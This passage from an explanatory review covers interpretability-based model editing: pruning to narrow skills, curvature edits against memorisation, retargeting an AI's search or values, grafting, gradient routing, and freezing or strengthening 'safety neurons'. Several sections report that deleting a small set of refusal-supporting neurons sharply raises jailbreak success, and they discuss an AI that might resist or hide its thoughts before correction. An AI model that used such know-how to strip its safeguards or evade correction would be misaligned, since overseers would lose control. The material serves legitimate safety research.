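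Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived. Some narrow systems also learn well from narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to be trained on a broad collection of text. But when a skill builds on simpler ones, a developer may have to train a broad model first and narrow it afterwards.

### Entangled subtasks and the group lasso

Narrowing a broad model would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To see whether this happens, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three single tasks and their composite. They pruned neurons to keep only one composite task, starting with the neurons whose ablation changed that task's loss least. Accuracy fell quickly, so they added 1,000 steps of recovery training on the task. This is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so if accuracy returned, part of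 the mechanism must have survived.

In many networks, some accuracy on the unwanted composite task could still be recovered after pruning as far as the wanted task allowed. In others, pruning removed the unwanted task permanently. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, so chance can determine whether two skills become entangled.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to separate the skills before pruning, using a penalty called the group lasso:

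$R(\theta) = \sum_{g \in G} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$

Each group $g$ contains the weights of one component, such as a neuron. The developer trains the model further on the wanted task alone, minimising $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ is the loss, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

The square root makes the penalty smaller when the same weights are concentrated in fewer neurons. Two neurons with a single weight of 1 each add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty, while one neuron with two weights of 1 adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty also pushes a neuron's weights toward zero just as strongly when they are small as when they are large. The more common penalty, the sum of squared weights, pushes less as the weights shrink, so it rarely brings them to zero. If the task doesn't use a neuron, nothing in the data counteracts the push, and the neuron's weights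 shrink to zero.

After 10,000 steps of this training with $\lambda = 0.001$, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they could no longer recover the unwanted composite task at any level of pruning. The group lasso had removed a skill without a forget set and partly created the separation the original network lacked.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

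Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with two ways of making a small model without a map. They trained one from scratch, and they used distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one.

The researchers began with handwritten digits. The large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised the ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Each small network had to recognise the even digits with 97% accuracy, and the researchers compared how many neurons and training examples each method needed. Pruning beat both alternatives, whether the researchers chose the neurons with the group lasso or by attribution score. Only pruning worked consistently below 25 neurons. Pruning the network to its final size in one step and then retraining it often worked best.

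For a harder test, Michaud and colleagues turned Llama-3.2-1B into a model for Python files. They removed 50% to 95% of its feed-forward neurons and 50% to 90% of the dimensions in its residual stream, then retrained it on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models predicted Python better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They call this finding tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings to each model's size. The comparison also leaves out the data Meta used to train the original model, so it favours pruning only when a general model already exists.

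The group lasso was less useful here than in the artificial task. It made the language model easier to prune but slightly worse at predicting Python. Pruning at once and then training the model to recover seemed more efficient.

### When random pruning does as well

Random pruning did as well as pruning by attribution score after recovery training, as mentioned earlier, and this is the most awkward result for functional maps. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream positions with each method. The model pruned by attribution was better at first. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, it had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3 on Python, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

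For someone who just wants a small model that predicts Python well, this map's only benefit was a head start in training. A developer with enough Python files could skip it.

The result is weaker evidence about maps in general, because this map was poor in places. Michaud and colleagues compared the logarithms of the attribution scores with those of the true ablation scores and found a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual stream positions. Choosing residual stream positions by attribution was therefore close to choosing them at random.

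Michaud and colleagues also measured performance only on Python. Two models can predict Python equally well even if only one of them can still predict chemistry text. A whitelist is meant to remove abilities outside the task, but the experiment doesn't show how many of those abilities survived either kind of pruning, as they acknowledge.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, did measure something outside the task. They pruned feed-forward neurons from four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or code, and used question answering and everyday conversation as the unwanted tasks. They scored each neuron by

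$S_n = \dfrac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{distractor}}}{\sigma_n + \epsilon}$

where the two means are the neuron's average activity on the wanted and unwanted tasks, and $\sigma_n$ is its standard deviation over all the texts. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons preserved mathematics and code better than removing random ones, in every model and at every level of pruning. It also changed the answers on the unwanted tasks more. When they removed the highest-scoring 10% instead, accuracy on the wanted task collapsed, while answers on the unwanted tasks stayed relatively stable.

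This map therefore affected which abilities survived. But Siam and colleagues compared it with random pruning only before recovery training, a stage at which Michaud and colleagues had also found an advantage. They also judged the unwanted tasks by how closely the answers resembled the original model's, and an answer can differ without being worse. Orgad and colleagues' work on harmful answers gives stronger evidence that the choice of components matters when the aim is removal, because deleting random weights there achieved almost nothing. A direct test would prune one copy of a model by a map and another at random, retrain both on the same narrow data, and then compare their abilities outside it.

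Siam and colleagues' models also recovered less completely. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after short fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples.

| Model | Original | 20% of neurons removed | After fine-tuning | 35% removed | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion weights | 94.5 | 85.7 | 88.3 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Code, 7 billion | 85.4 | 65.9 | 78.1 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
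| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8 | 32.9 | 44.5 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Accuracy doesn't measure all of the damage from removing neurons. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model failed to end 99.7% of its answers properly, often repeating itself after a correct solution. Fine-tuning reduced this to 22.8%. Longer training on more varied data might have repaired more of the damage, but these figures suggest that recovering the loss doesn't prove a model can still do its job.

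### A two-part map from loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, drew a much coarser map in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. It only separates the parts of a weight matrix that the model uses on many texts from those it uses on few. They wanted to stop models from reciting their training text while keeping their general abilities. Goodfire's plainer account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, links it to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might improve if developers removed some of their knowledge and kept a "cognitive core".

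Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. In the earlier example of $L = (w-1)^2$, the slope at $w = 1$ is zero but the curvature is 2, so curvature detects a weight that the attribution score misses.

For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a slight change to the weights along them spoils the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Averaged over all the texts, their curvatures are 0.1 and 1. Directions used for recitation therefore look flatter on average than directions that many texts share.

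Computing every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, they built a matrix $A$ from the activations entering it and a matrix $G$ from the gradients at its output. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$ split $W$ into components:

$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$

$C_{ij}$ is the size of a component, and its average curvature is roughly $\lambda_i \mu_j$, the product of the two eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues kept components in order of curvature, highest first, until they had 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. If $G$ had eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $A$ had 3 and 1, the four curvatures would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is 60% of the total of 20, so they would delete the other three components.

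They edited three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training text. The edit needs no forget set, though they did use some memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to keep. The abilities they tested survived to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
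| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics was mostly in the arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorised many sums or calculates with precise mechanisms that few texts require. In either case, rarely used components can still be needed, and an engineer who deleted the flat components on the assumption that they only served recitation would also have damaged the model's arithmetic.

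The pattern was similar for facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest relations tested, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

The experiment also offers some evidence that choosing which weights to keep by a general rule removes memorized text that nobody listed. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, a method that uses a forget set, a list of text the model should stop reciting, to learn which weights to remove. Both methods nearly eliminated recitation of passages from the training text. The model still recited 60.0% of historical quotations, which were not in the forget set, after Balanced Subnet, but only 16.1% after the curvature edit. But Balanced Subnet did less harm to mathematics, leaving accuracy on GSM8K at 61.0%.

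The edit leaves a safety gap because a model that has forgotten a dangerous recipe but still answers well from supplied text could help a user who pastes the recipe in. Merullo and colleagues also expect that memorised text may return after further training. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and suggests training the model after the edit to restore useful abilities such as arithmetic.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, 2026) found the same kind of separation in networks small enough for them to calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They trained an image classifier to memorise labels for 500 images of random noise. Keeping only about 45 directions in its first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise fell below 30%. The same edit to the last layer didn't separate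 performance on photographs from performance on noise at all.

The separation also depended on the data used to compute the curvature. In a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, memorised and general content separated well in one late layer when Bernstein and colleagues used correctly labelled images, but much less well when they included the wrong labels. A developer who uses curvature still has to choose a good sample of what to keep. Bernstein and colleagues add that this kind of edit can't delete individual items, which unlearning requires.

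### Saving computation and removing an ability

Many engineers want a map of one skill to make a model cheaper to run rather than safer, and a method can achieve either goal without the other.

Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *SEAP*, select parts afresh for each input. They sorted tasks into five kinds: code, mathematics, common sense, reading and factual knowledge. For each kind, they ran examples through the model and scored every neuron. One version of the score is

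$s = \lVert h \rVert_2^2 \cdot \lVert w \rVert_1$

where $h$ holds the neuron's activations on those examples and $w$ holds the weights that carry its signal onwards. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and has large outgoing weights. When a prompt arrives, a small router predicts the kind of task and switches off the neurons and attention heads with low scores for it.

With 20% of these parts off, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights averaged 57.9% on nine multiple-choice tests, against 59.4% for the full model. A standard method that used the same score to make one fixed selection averaged 52.6%. With half the parts off, selecting by task averaged 46.7% and the fixed selection averaged 32.9%. Selecting parts by task may not explain the whole advantage, because Liang and colleagues also pruned sensitive layers more lightly, while the standard method pruned all layers equally.

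SEAP saves computation but doesn't remove any of the model's abilities, because all the weights remain available. A request for malware would lead the router to select the parts for code.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ranks attention heads and neurons by their effect on a chosen behaviour and sets the weights of the lowest-ranked ones to zero. This disables them but saves nothing, because the computer still multiplies by the zeros. The savings come only when the toolkit writes out a smaller model without those parts. Siam and colleagues deleted neurons outright. Removing 35% of them from a 7-billion-weight model cut its memory use from 14.3 to 10.6 gigabytes and made it 19% faster.

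*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a map of one skill, reasoning, to choose which individual weights to prune. The method ablates each attention head, measures how much the loss rises on reasoning problems, and uses the results to adjust the importance of every weight. It then sets the least important weights to zero wherever they are, so the matrices keep their original size.

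To judge whether such pruning has narrowed a model, an engineer also needs to test skills outside the target. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) tracks performance on a target domain and on general tasks as pruning removes more attention heads and feed-forward neurons. An engineer compressing a model would usually count a drop on the general tasks as damage, but one building a whitelist of parts to keep intends that drop.

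## Reusing and protecting parts

Besides pruning a component, an engineer can protect it during later training, copy it into another model, or redirect it towards a new goal. Protecting it requires the least knowledge, because the engineer only needs to know where it is. Copying it also requires a recipient model that provides the right kind of input and can use the output. Redirecting it requires the most knowledge, because the engineer has to know how the network represents goals and where it uses them, which a rough map doesn't show.

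### Retargeting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on two assumptions:

- The AI has an internal concept of something its developers would want it to pursue, such as human values or the user's intentions. This follows from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.
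- The AI has developed a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for actions that achieve it.

A navigation app has this second property. One routine finds routes and a separate variable holds the destination, so changing the variable sends the driver elsewhere without changing the routine. In Wentworth's proposal, developers would locate the concept and the search process, then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended, but they would still have to choose a good goal.

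Wentworth pointed out several difficulties himself. Developers would probably have to write the target in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They would also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, starting while it was only partly formed, so that the AI didn't become misaligned first. He also thought the method was too fragile to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

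In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted the second assumption. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but most of the work would then be deciding which plans to consider, so changing the goal used in the final comparison may have little effect.

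The two then argued about A* search, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising options first. It ranks each point $n$ by

$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of reaching the point and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. In a maze, $h$ could be the straight-line distance to the exit. If an engineer moves the goal but leaves $h$ pointing at the old exit, the search explores the wrong corridors first. Shah argued that a powerful system would need estimates so specific to its goal that nobody would know how to rewrite them. Wentworth replied that a system can generate its own estimates by simplifying the problem. If it ignores the walls, the shortest route is a straight line, and that estimate works for any destination.

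Wentworth's best evidence for a retargetable search is that people can evidently apply the same planning ability to many goals. He listed tasks a colleague had taken on, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that an AI might have a search process that calls itself to solve subproblems, and that developers could retarget only the outermost call. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on habits tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

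Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with estimates of which moves lead to a win. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, those estimates would be useless. A retargeted AI might therefore lose to rivals built for their goals from the start. Others answered that a general AI has to handle many goals anyway, and that an inefficient AI with a good goal might be enough if competition were mild.

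The proposal is also no use until interpretability tools are very good. Shah contrasted it with debate, a method in which AIs criticise each other's answers for a judge. A debater could use even a crude map, for example by pointing out that its opponent's neurons for pathogens are active. One commenter suggested a less demanding version of Wentworth's idea, in which developers who could only read a search's target would restart training with different settings until the target was right.

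The first assumption has problems too. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that systems represent things only as precisely as their training objective requires. An AI's concept of human values might therefore be too imprecise to serve as a goal.

### Byrnes's plan

In his *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, assumes that future developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with two separate parts. A world model learns concepts, and a value function scores each thought or plan by how desirable it is. Because the developers design this division, they know where the value function is before training starts, so his plan doesn't require finding a search process.

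The plan has four steps:

1. Train the AI until it has learned the concept of "human flourishing" from human language.
2. Find the activations that represent the concept, perhaps by recording which neurons are active when someone in a video says the words.
3. Check that these activations represent human flourishing and not, for example, a person saying "human flourishing" in a video.
4. Edit the value function so that the concept has a very high value.

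As a simple model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its concepts:

$V = \sum_i w_i v_i$

Suppose the edit gives the concept of human flourishing a value of 10 and every other concept a value of 0. If human flourishing makes up 30% of a plan to build a hospital and 5% of a plan to build a casino, the plans score 3 and 0.5. The AI would prefer the hospital, though nobody has changed how it makes plans.

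An AI that valued only human flourishing might neglect to recharge its batteries. Byrnes suggests letting the AI's old values fade gradually while the learning algorithm assigns new value to whatever proves useful for human flourishing. But the AI might eventually pursue those useful things at the expense of human flourishing.

The main uncertainty is what happens as the AI learns. "Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and new knowledge or technology could separate them. The AI would then have to decide which ones to value, and the plan gives developers no control over that decision. Developers would also have to make the edit after the AI understood the concept but before it could resist or hide its thoughts. Byrnes called the plan mediocre because he couldn't tell whether it would lead to a good future.

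*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) counts Byrnes's plan as one of two that stand out for being specific and practical, but acknowledges that they are untested. Byrnes has since become more critical, writing in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that this type of plan has "severe issues", which might not be solvable, and seems to clash with an AI that keeps learning and extending its concepts.

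*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* proposes a plan that requires a separate value function, which today's language models don't come with. A comment on it suggests that the plan could become relevant to these models if they come to resemble agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions.

### A maze solver with an editable goal

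Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a much simpler system in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network of 3.5 million weights that earlier researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

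The network's choice of route was partly predictable from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. In 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, a classifier using these distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The network therefore seemed to pursue different goals in different circumstances.

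The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the activations in all 11 with activations from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also a little other information.

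They then set a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value. The network often headed for the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to the target:

$P = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$

For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, $P$ is about 0.71. In small mazes with no cheese, the average $P$ over all targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked worst for targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

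This is a good example of what a rough map can do, because the researchers found the channels by eye and redirected the network without retraining it or working out how it plans a route. The experiment is weaker support for Wentworth's proposal, because the edit makes the network act as though the cheese were somewhere else, which is closer to giving it false information than a new goal. Mini and colleagues didn't make it seek something other than cheese, and the experiment doesn't show that the network contains a general-purpose search.

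### Grafting a skill

Transplanting is easiest between two versions of the same model. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on a task and then looked for the smallest set of changed weights that could carry the new skill back to the original. They call this grafting:

$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$

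Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning. The mask $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight copied from the fine-tuned model and 0 for each weight left unchanged, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If a weight was 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.35 afterwards, the grafted model uses 0.35 where the mask is 1 and 0.30 where it is 0.

The researchers started with the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the mask to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. In RoBERTa, copying about 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. On single-sentence tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, average accuracy was 92.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91.3% after grafting. On tasks that compare two sentences, it was 84.3% after fine-tuning and 80.9% after grafting. GPT-2 needed a larger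 share of the weights, 0.05%. The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than the fully fine-tuned models' confidence did.

When the researchers fine-tuned one model on several tasks at once, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, except where the tasks were similar. Grafting the weights for some tasks onto the original model gave it those skills and related ones, but not the others. An engineer could therefore choose which newly learned skills to transfer.

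However, the grafted weights don't contain the whole skill. When the researchers set the remaining weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even if they kept 90% of its weights. The graft relies on the original model's existing language ability. It also relies on the two models sharing a starting point, so that each weight has the same role in both, which isn't guaranteed when a region is copied into an unrelated model.

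The fine-tuning method also partly determined whether there was a compact part to find, as the training method did with Michaud and colleagues' group lasso. Panigrahi and colleagues found no small region that worked well when they used AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, but they did find such regions when they added a penalty on the total change in the weights.

Once the researchers had a mask, they could return to the original model and train only the selected weights. This usually did slightly better than grafting. On one task that matches questions with answers, it reached 87.4%, compared with 84.7% for grafting and 88.0% for full fine-tuning. This is more encouraging than the result from Bhandari and colleagues, who trained one community of weight matrices and found no clear advantage over training a random set. But finding the mask required a fully fine-tuned model, so the method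 saves no training the first time.

*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) extends grafting by combining regions from several fine-tuned models into one model. It uses a penalty to control each region's size more precisely. Its method for finding regions did about as well as Panigrahi and colleagues' method on twelve language tasks, and produced better merged models on eight image tasks.

### Donor components and just-in-time assembly

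A donor component can also replace a damaged one. Tomaszewski's program intervened on his artificial network, observed the results, and learned to identify the two components that had standby duplicates. He had built the duplicates in, so this shows that a program can detect a suitable donor, but not that trained models contain any.

Tomaszewski also tested a program that predicts which repairs will protect a damaged network. On small pictures of clothing, it did better than trying repairs directly with the same amount of computation. On a harder set of photographs and a larger network, it had almost no advantage.

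A forum proposal goes further and would assemble a whole AI system from parts only when the system is needed. It draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts strongly affect each other. Factories that handle nuclear fuel reduce the risk by bringing together only as much enriched uranium as a job requires. Similarly, an AI system would load the modules needed for a query, answer it, and then remove or reset them. Engineers could test each module separately. An AI with harmful long-term plans would also have little time to carry them out, because a fresh copy would take over its unfinished work.

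The proposal's author cites Model Disassembling and Assembling, which extracts the parts of an image classifier that recognise one category. The extracted parts usually did as well as the original classifier on that category, or better, though performance sometimes fell when researchers combined many of them. Image categories are much easier to separate than a language model's skills, which may share weights. The author acknowledges this problem and the cost of repeated retraining, and doesn't claim that modularity solves alignment.

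Developers can already swap small sets of added weights, called adapters, in and out of a language model. But removing an adapter only removes what it added, so any dangerous ability in the shared model underneath remains available for every query. Resetting the modules may also fail to interrupt a harmful plan if the notes passed to the next copy contain that plan.

### Freezing the components that support refusals

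Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. A developer who knows which components support refusals could freeze them, keeping their weights fixed while training the rest.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, expected this to require few components, because safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between answering and refusing. They scored the neurons and channels of two Llama models by

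$I_j = \text{Var}(x_j)\,\lVert W_j \rVert^2$

where $\text{Var}(x_j)$ is how much the unit's activation varies over a dataset and $W_j$ holds its outgoing weights. They computed one score on harmful requests and another on general tasks, then used the scores to sort the units into four groups. Safety units matter mainly for the first dataset, utility units mainly for the second, mixed units for both, and redundant units for neither.

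They tested the groups by deleting them. The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. An attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request. The attack figures are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually supply.

| Deleted units | Share of all units | Accuracy on general tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.3% | 18% |
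| Safety | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
| Utility | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |

Deleting the safety units had a large and specific effect. Deleting the utility units also weakened refusals, so that group is less specific than its name suggests. Because about 70% of the units were mixed, most of the network can't be assigned to safety or utility alone.

Li and Kim then fine-tuned the models on two sets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. Without freezing, more than half of Llama 2's safety units became mixed units during training on Dolly, and some mixed units became utility units. To prevent this, they froze the safety units and the most important mixed units, about 7.5% in total. In a second version, they froze the safety units and all the mixed units. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a highly harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

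| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With 7.5% frozen | With all safety and mixed units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing 7.5% of the units prevented about half of the increase in Llama 2 but only about a fifth to a quarter in Llama 3. Li and Kim used a somewhat different set-up for Llama 3 because they had limited computing power, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, their claim that freezing lets a model retain its safety is too strong for these figures.

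One likely reason is that a unit's function can change even when its weights are frozen. Fine-tuning can still change the earlier components that supply its input or the later components that use its output.

### Redundant units as spare capacity

Safety training can also damage useful abilities, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. To try to avoid this, Li and Kim trained the original Llama model with 7 billion weights on the Alpaca dataset but updated only the 20% of its units that seemed most redundant.

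| | Before training | All weights trained | Only redundant units trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.2% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.2% | 37.8% | 33.7% |
| Helpfulness, first reply | 1.32 | 2.83 | 3.50 |

Training only the redundant units improved mathematics and helpfulness more than training the whole model did, but it missed most of the gain in general knowledge that full training produced. The experiment used Alpaca, a dataset that teaches models to follow instructions, so it doesn't show that redundant units can learn to refuse harmful requests. Li and Kim assume the result also applies to safety because safety is one part of alignment. Some of these units might also be backups for other components, so retraining them could make the model less robust.

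### Strengthening safety neurons

Developers can also strengthen the components they have mapped. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this in models that accept text, images and audio. Such models may refuse a harmful request when it is all text but comply when part of it is an image or recording.

For each type of input, the researchers scored feed-forward neurons by their average activation multiplied by the length of their output vector. They took the top 3% in each layer on harmful requests and excluded any that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones. Neurons that remained for all three types of input formed the shared set. Switching off this set in a Qwen model raised the average attack success rate from 29.1% to 45.2% and left general ability almost unchanged. With random neurons switched off instead, the rate was 30.4%.

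Yu, Shen and colleagues then tripled the activations of the shared neurons. In the Qwen model, the attack success rate fell from 51.2% to 12.2% for requests that combined text and images, and from 23.2% to 8.0% for text and audio. In a second method, they fine-tuned only these neurons, changing about 0.05% of the model's weights. They report that both methods preserve general ability without making the model refuse too often.

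Li and Kim's freezing tries to stop later training from eroding a safeguard, while SafeNexus tries to make the safeguard stronger. Both are easier when only a few neurons support refusals, but so is an attack by someone who has access to the weights and can delete those neurons. SafeNeuron, another 2026 method, therefore does almost the opposite of SafeNexus. It finds the safety neurons and suppresses them during safety training, so that other neurons have to learn the same function. Spreading out the safeguard should make it harder to remove, but also harder for a developer to map, freeze or strengthen.

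## Training a model so that functions sit in known parts

A map drawn after training depends on where the functions ended up, which training partly controls. Michaud and colleagues' group lasso concentrated a skill in fewer neurons, while SafeNeuron spread refusals over more of them. A developer can go further and choose the location in advance by reserving some components for one subject, making the network learn the subject there, and deleting those components later if necessary.

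This kind of removal is usually compared with data filtering, which works well because nobody can easily recover knowledge that a model never had. But filtering requires finding the unwanted material among a vast number of documents, and affordable classifiers make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are not hazardous. Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants a model with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and one without it for everybody else has to train twice.

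### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a training method that lets each kind of data update only chosen components. In its simplest form, a text $x$ of kind $k$ changes the weights $\theta$ by the rule

$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m_k \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\nabla_\theta L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss. The mask $m_k$ has one entry for each weight. An entry of 1 lets texts of kind $k$ change that weight, and an entry of 0 protects it. In ordinary training every entry is 1. The mask affects only the update, so the model still uses protected weights to predict the text.

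Suppose a model's prediction about a virology text is the sum of two weights, $u$ in the general part of the network and $v$ in a removable part. The right answer is 1, so the loss is $(1-u-v)^2$. The model has already learned a little virology from general text, so $u = 0.2$, while $v = 0$. The slope of the loss is $-1.6$ for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step of ordinary training raises both by 0.4, which makes the prediction exactly 1. If the developer then deletes $v$, the prediction is still 0.6, because half of the increase went to the general part.

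If the mask for virology text is 0 for $u$ and 1 for $v$, the same step raises only $v$, and the prediction becomes 0.6. Further steps bring $v$ close to 0.8 and the prediction close to 1. Deleting $v$ returns the prediction to 0.2, the value it would have had if the model had never read the virology text.

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty on large activations. A separate decoder, trained on the second half alone, could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is hard to get without routing. A network trained without it on only one of the two sets of digits still kept enough information in its compressed form to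 rebuild the other set.

### Absorption

A developer whose labels are good enough for routing could use them to filter the data instead. Cloud and colleagues choose routing mainly because of an effect they call absorption, in which routing some of the data on a subject also localises what the model learns from related unlabelled data.

The two-weight example shows how this could work. After training on labelled virology, $u$ is 0.2 and $v$ is about 0.8. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology text, both weights are free to change because the developer doesn't know the text's topic. But $v$ already brings the prediction close to 1, so the gradient is close to zero and $u$ hardly changes. This only happens if $v$, the removable part, is active when the model reads the text. If $v$ were switched off, the prediction would be 0.2, and the step would raise $u$ to 0.6.

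In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

### Expand, route, ablate

To remove an ability, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure with three steps:

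1. Expand: add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Route: train the model on all the data, but on selected tokens in the forget set, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly train on the retain set to repair the damage.

With a negative learning rate, this procedure makes the original neurons worse at the unwanted text rather than only keeping them from learning it.

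They tested the procedure on a model with 28 million weights that they trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They varied the share of these stories they labeled and treated the unlabeled ones as stories to retain. When some labels were missing, the procedure removed more than data filtering did, both immediately and after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

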